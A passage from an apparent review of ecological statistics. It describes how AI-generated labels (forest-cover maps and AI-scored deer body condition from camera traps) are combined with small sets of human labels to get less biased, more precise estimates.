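They extend the idea to regression. In one test, they related forest cover in the United States to elevation, using 67,968 points from a map and 500 labelled points. The map alone understated how strongly forest cover falls with elevation, and its 95% interval missed the true value. Combining the map with the labels gave an interval that contained the true value and was much narrower than the one from the labels alone. Across their tests, adding the map improved precision as much as having up to 17 times as many labels. These were ordinary regressions, so it is still unknown whether the method could recover a lost response like that of the nilgai.

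Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, instead combine AI and human labels in one statistical model. They studied the body condition of deer in North Carolina on a scale from 1 (bony) to 5 (plump). An AI model scored 104,464 pictures in about 40 minutes, which would have taken a person more than five months, and people scored 92 of them. The statistical model treats each deer's true condition as unknown and both scores as imperfect evidence of it. It also keeps the AI's low-confidence scores, because discarding them could bias the result if, for example, thin deer are harder to score. They found that males in the mating season were in better condition than other deer, and that condition was higher in green, open habitats. But with only 92 human scores, these results depend heavily on the model's assumptions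 about how the AI makes mistakes.
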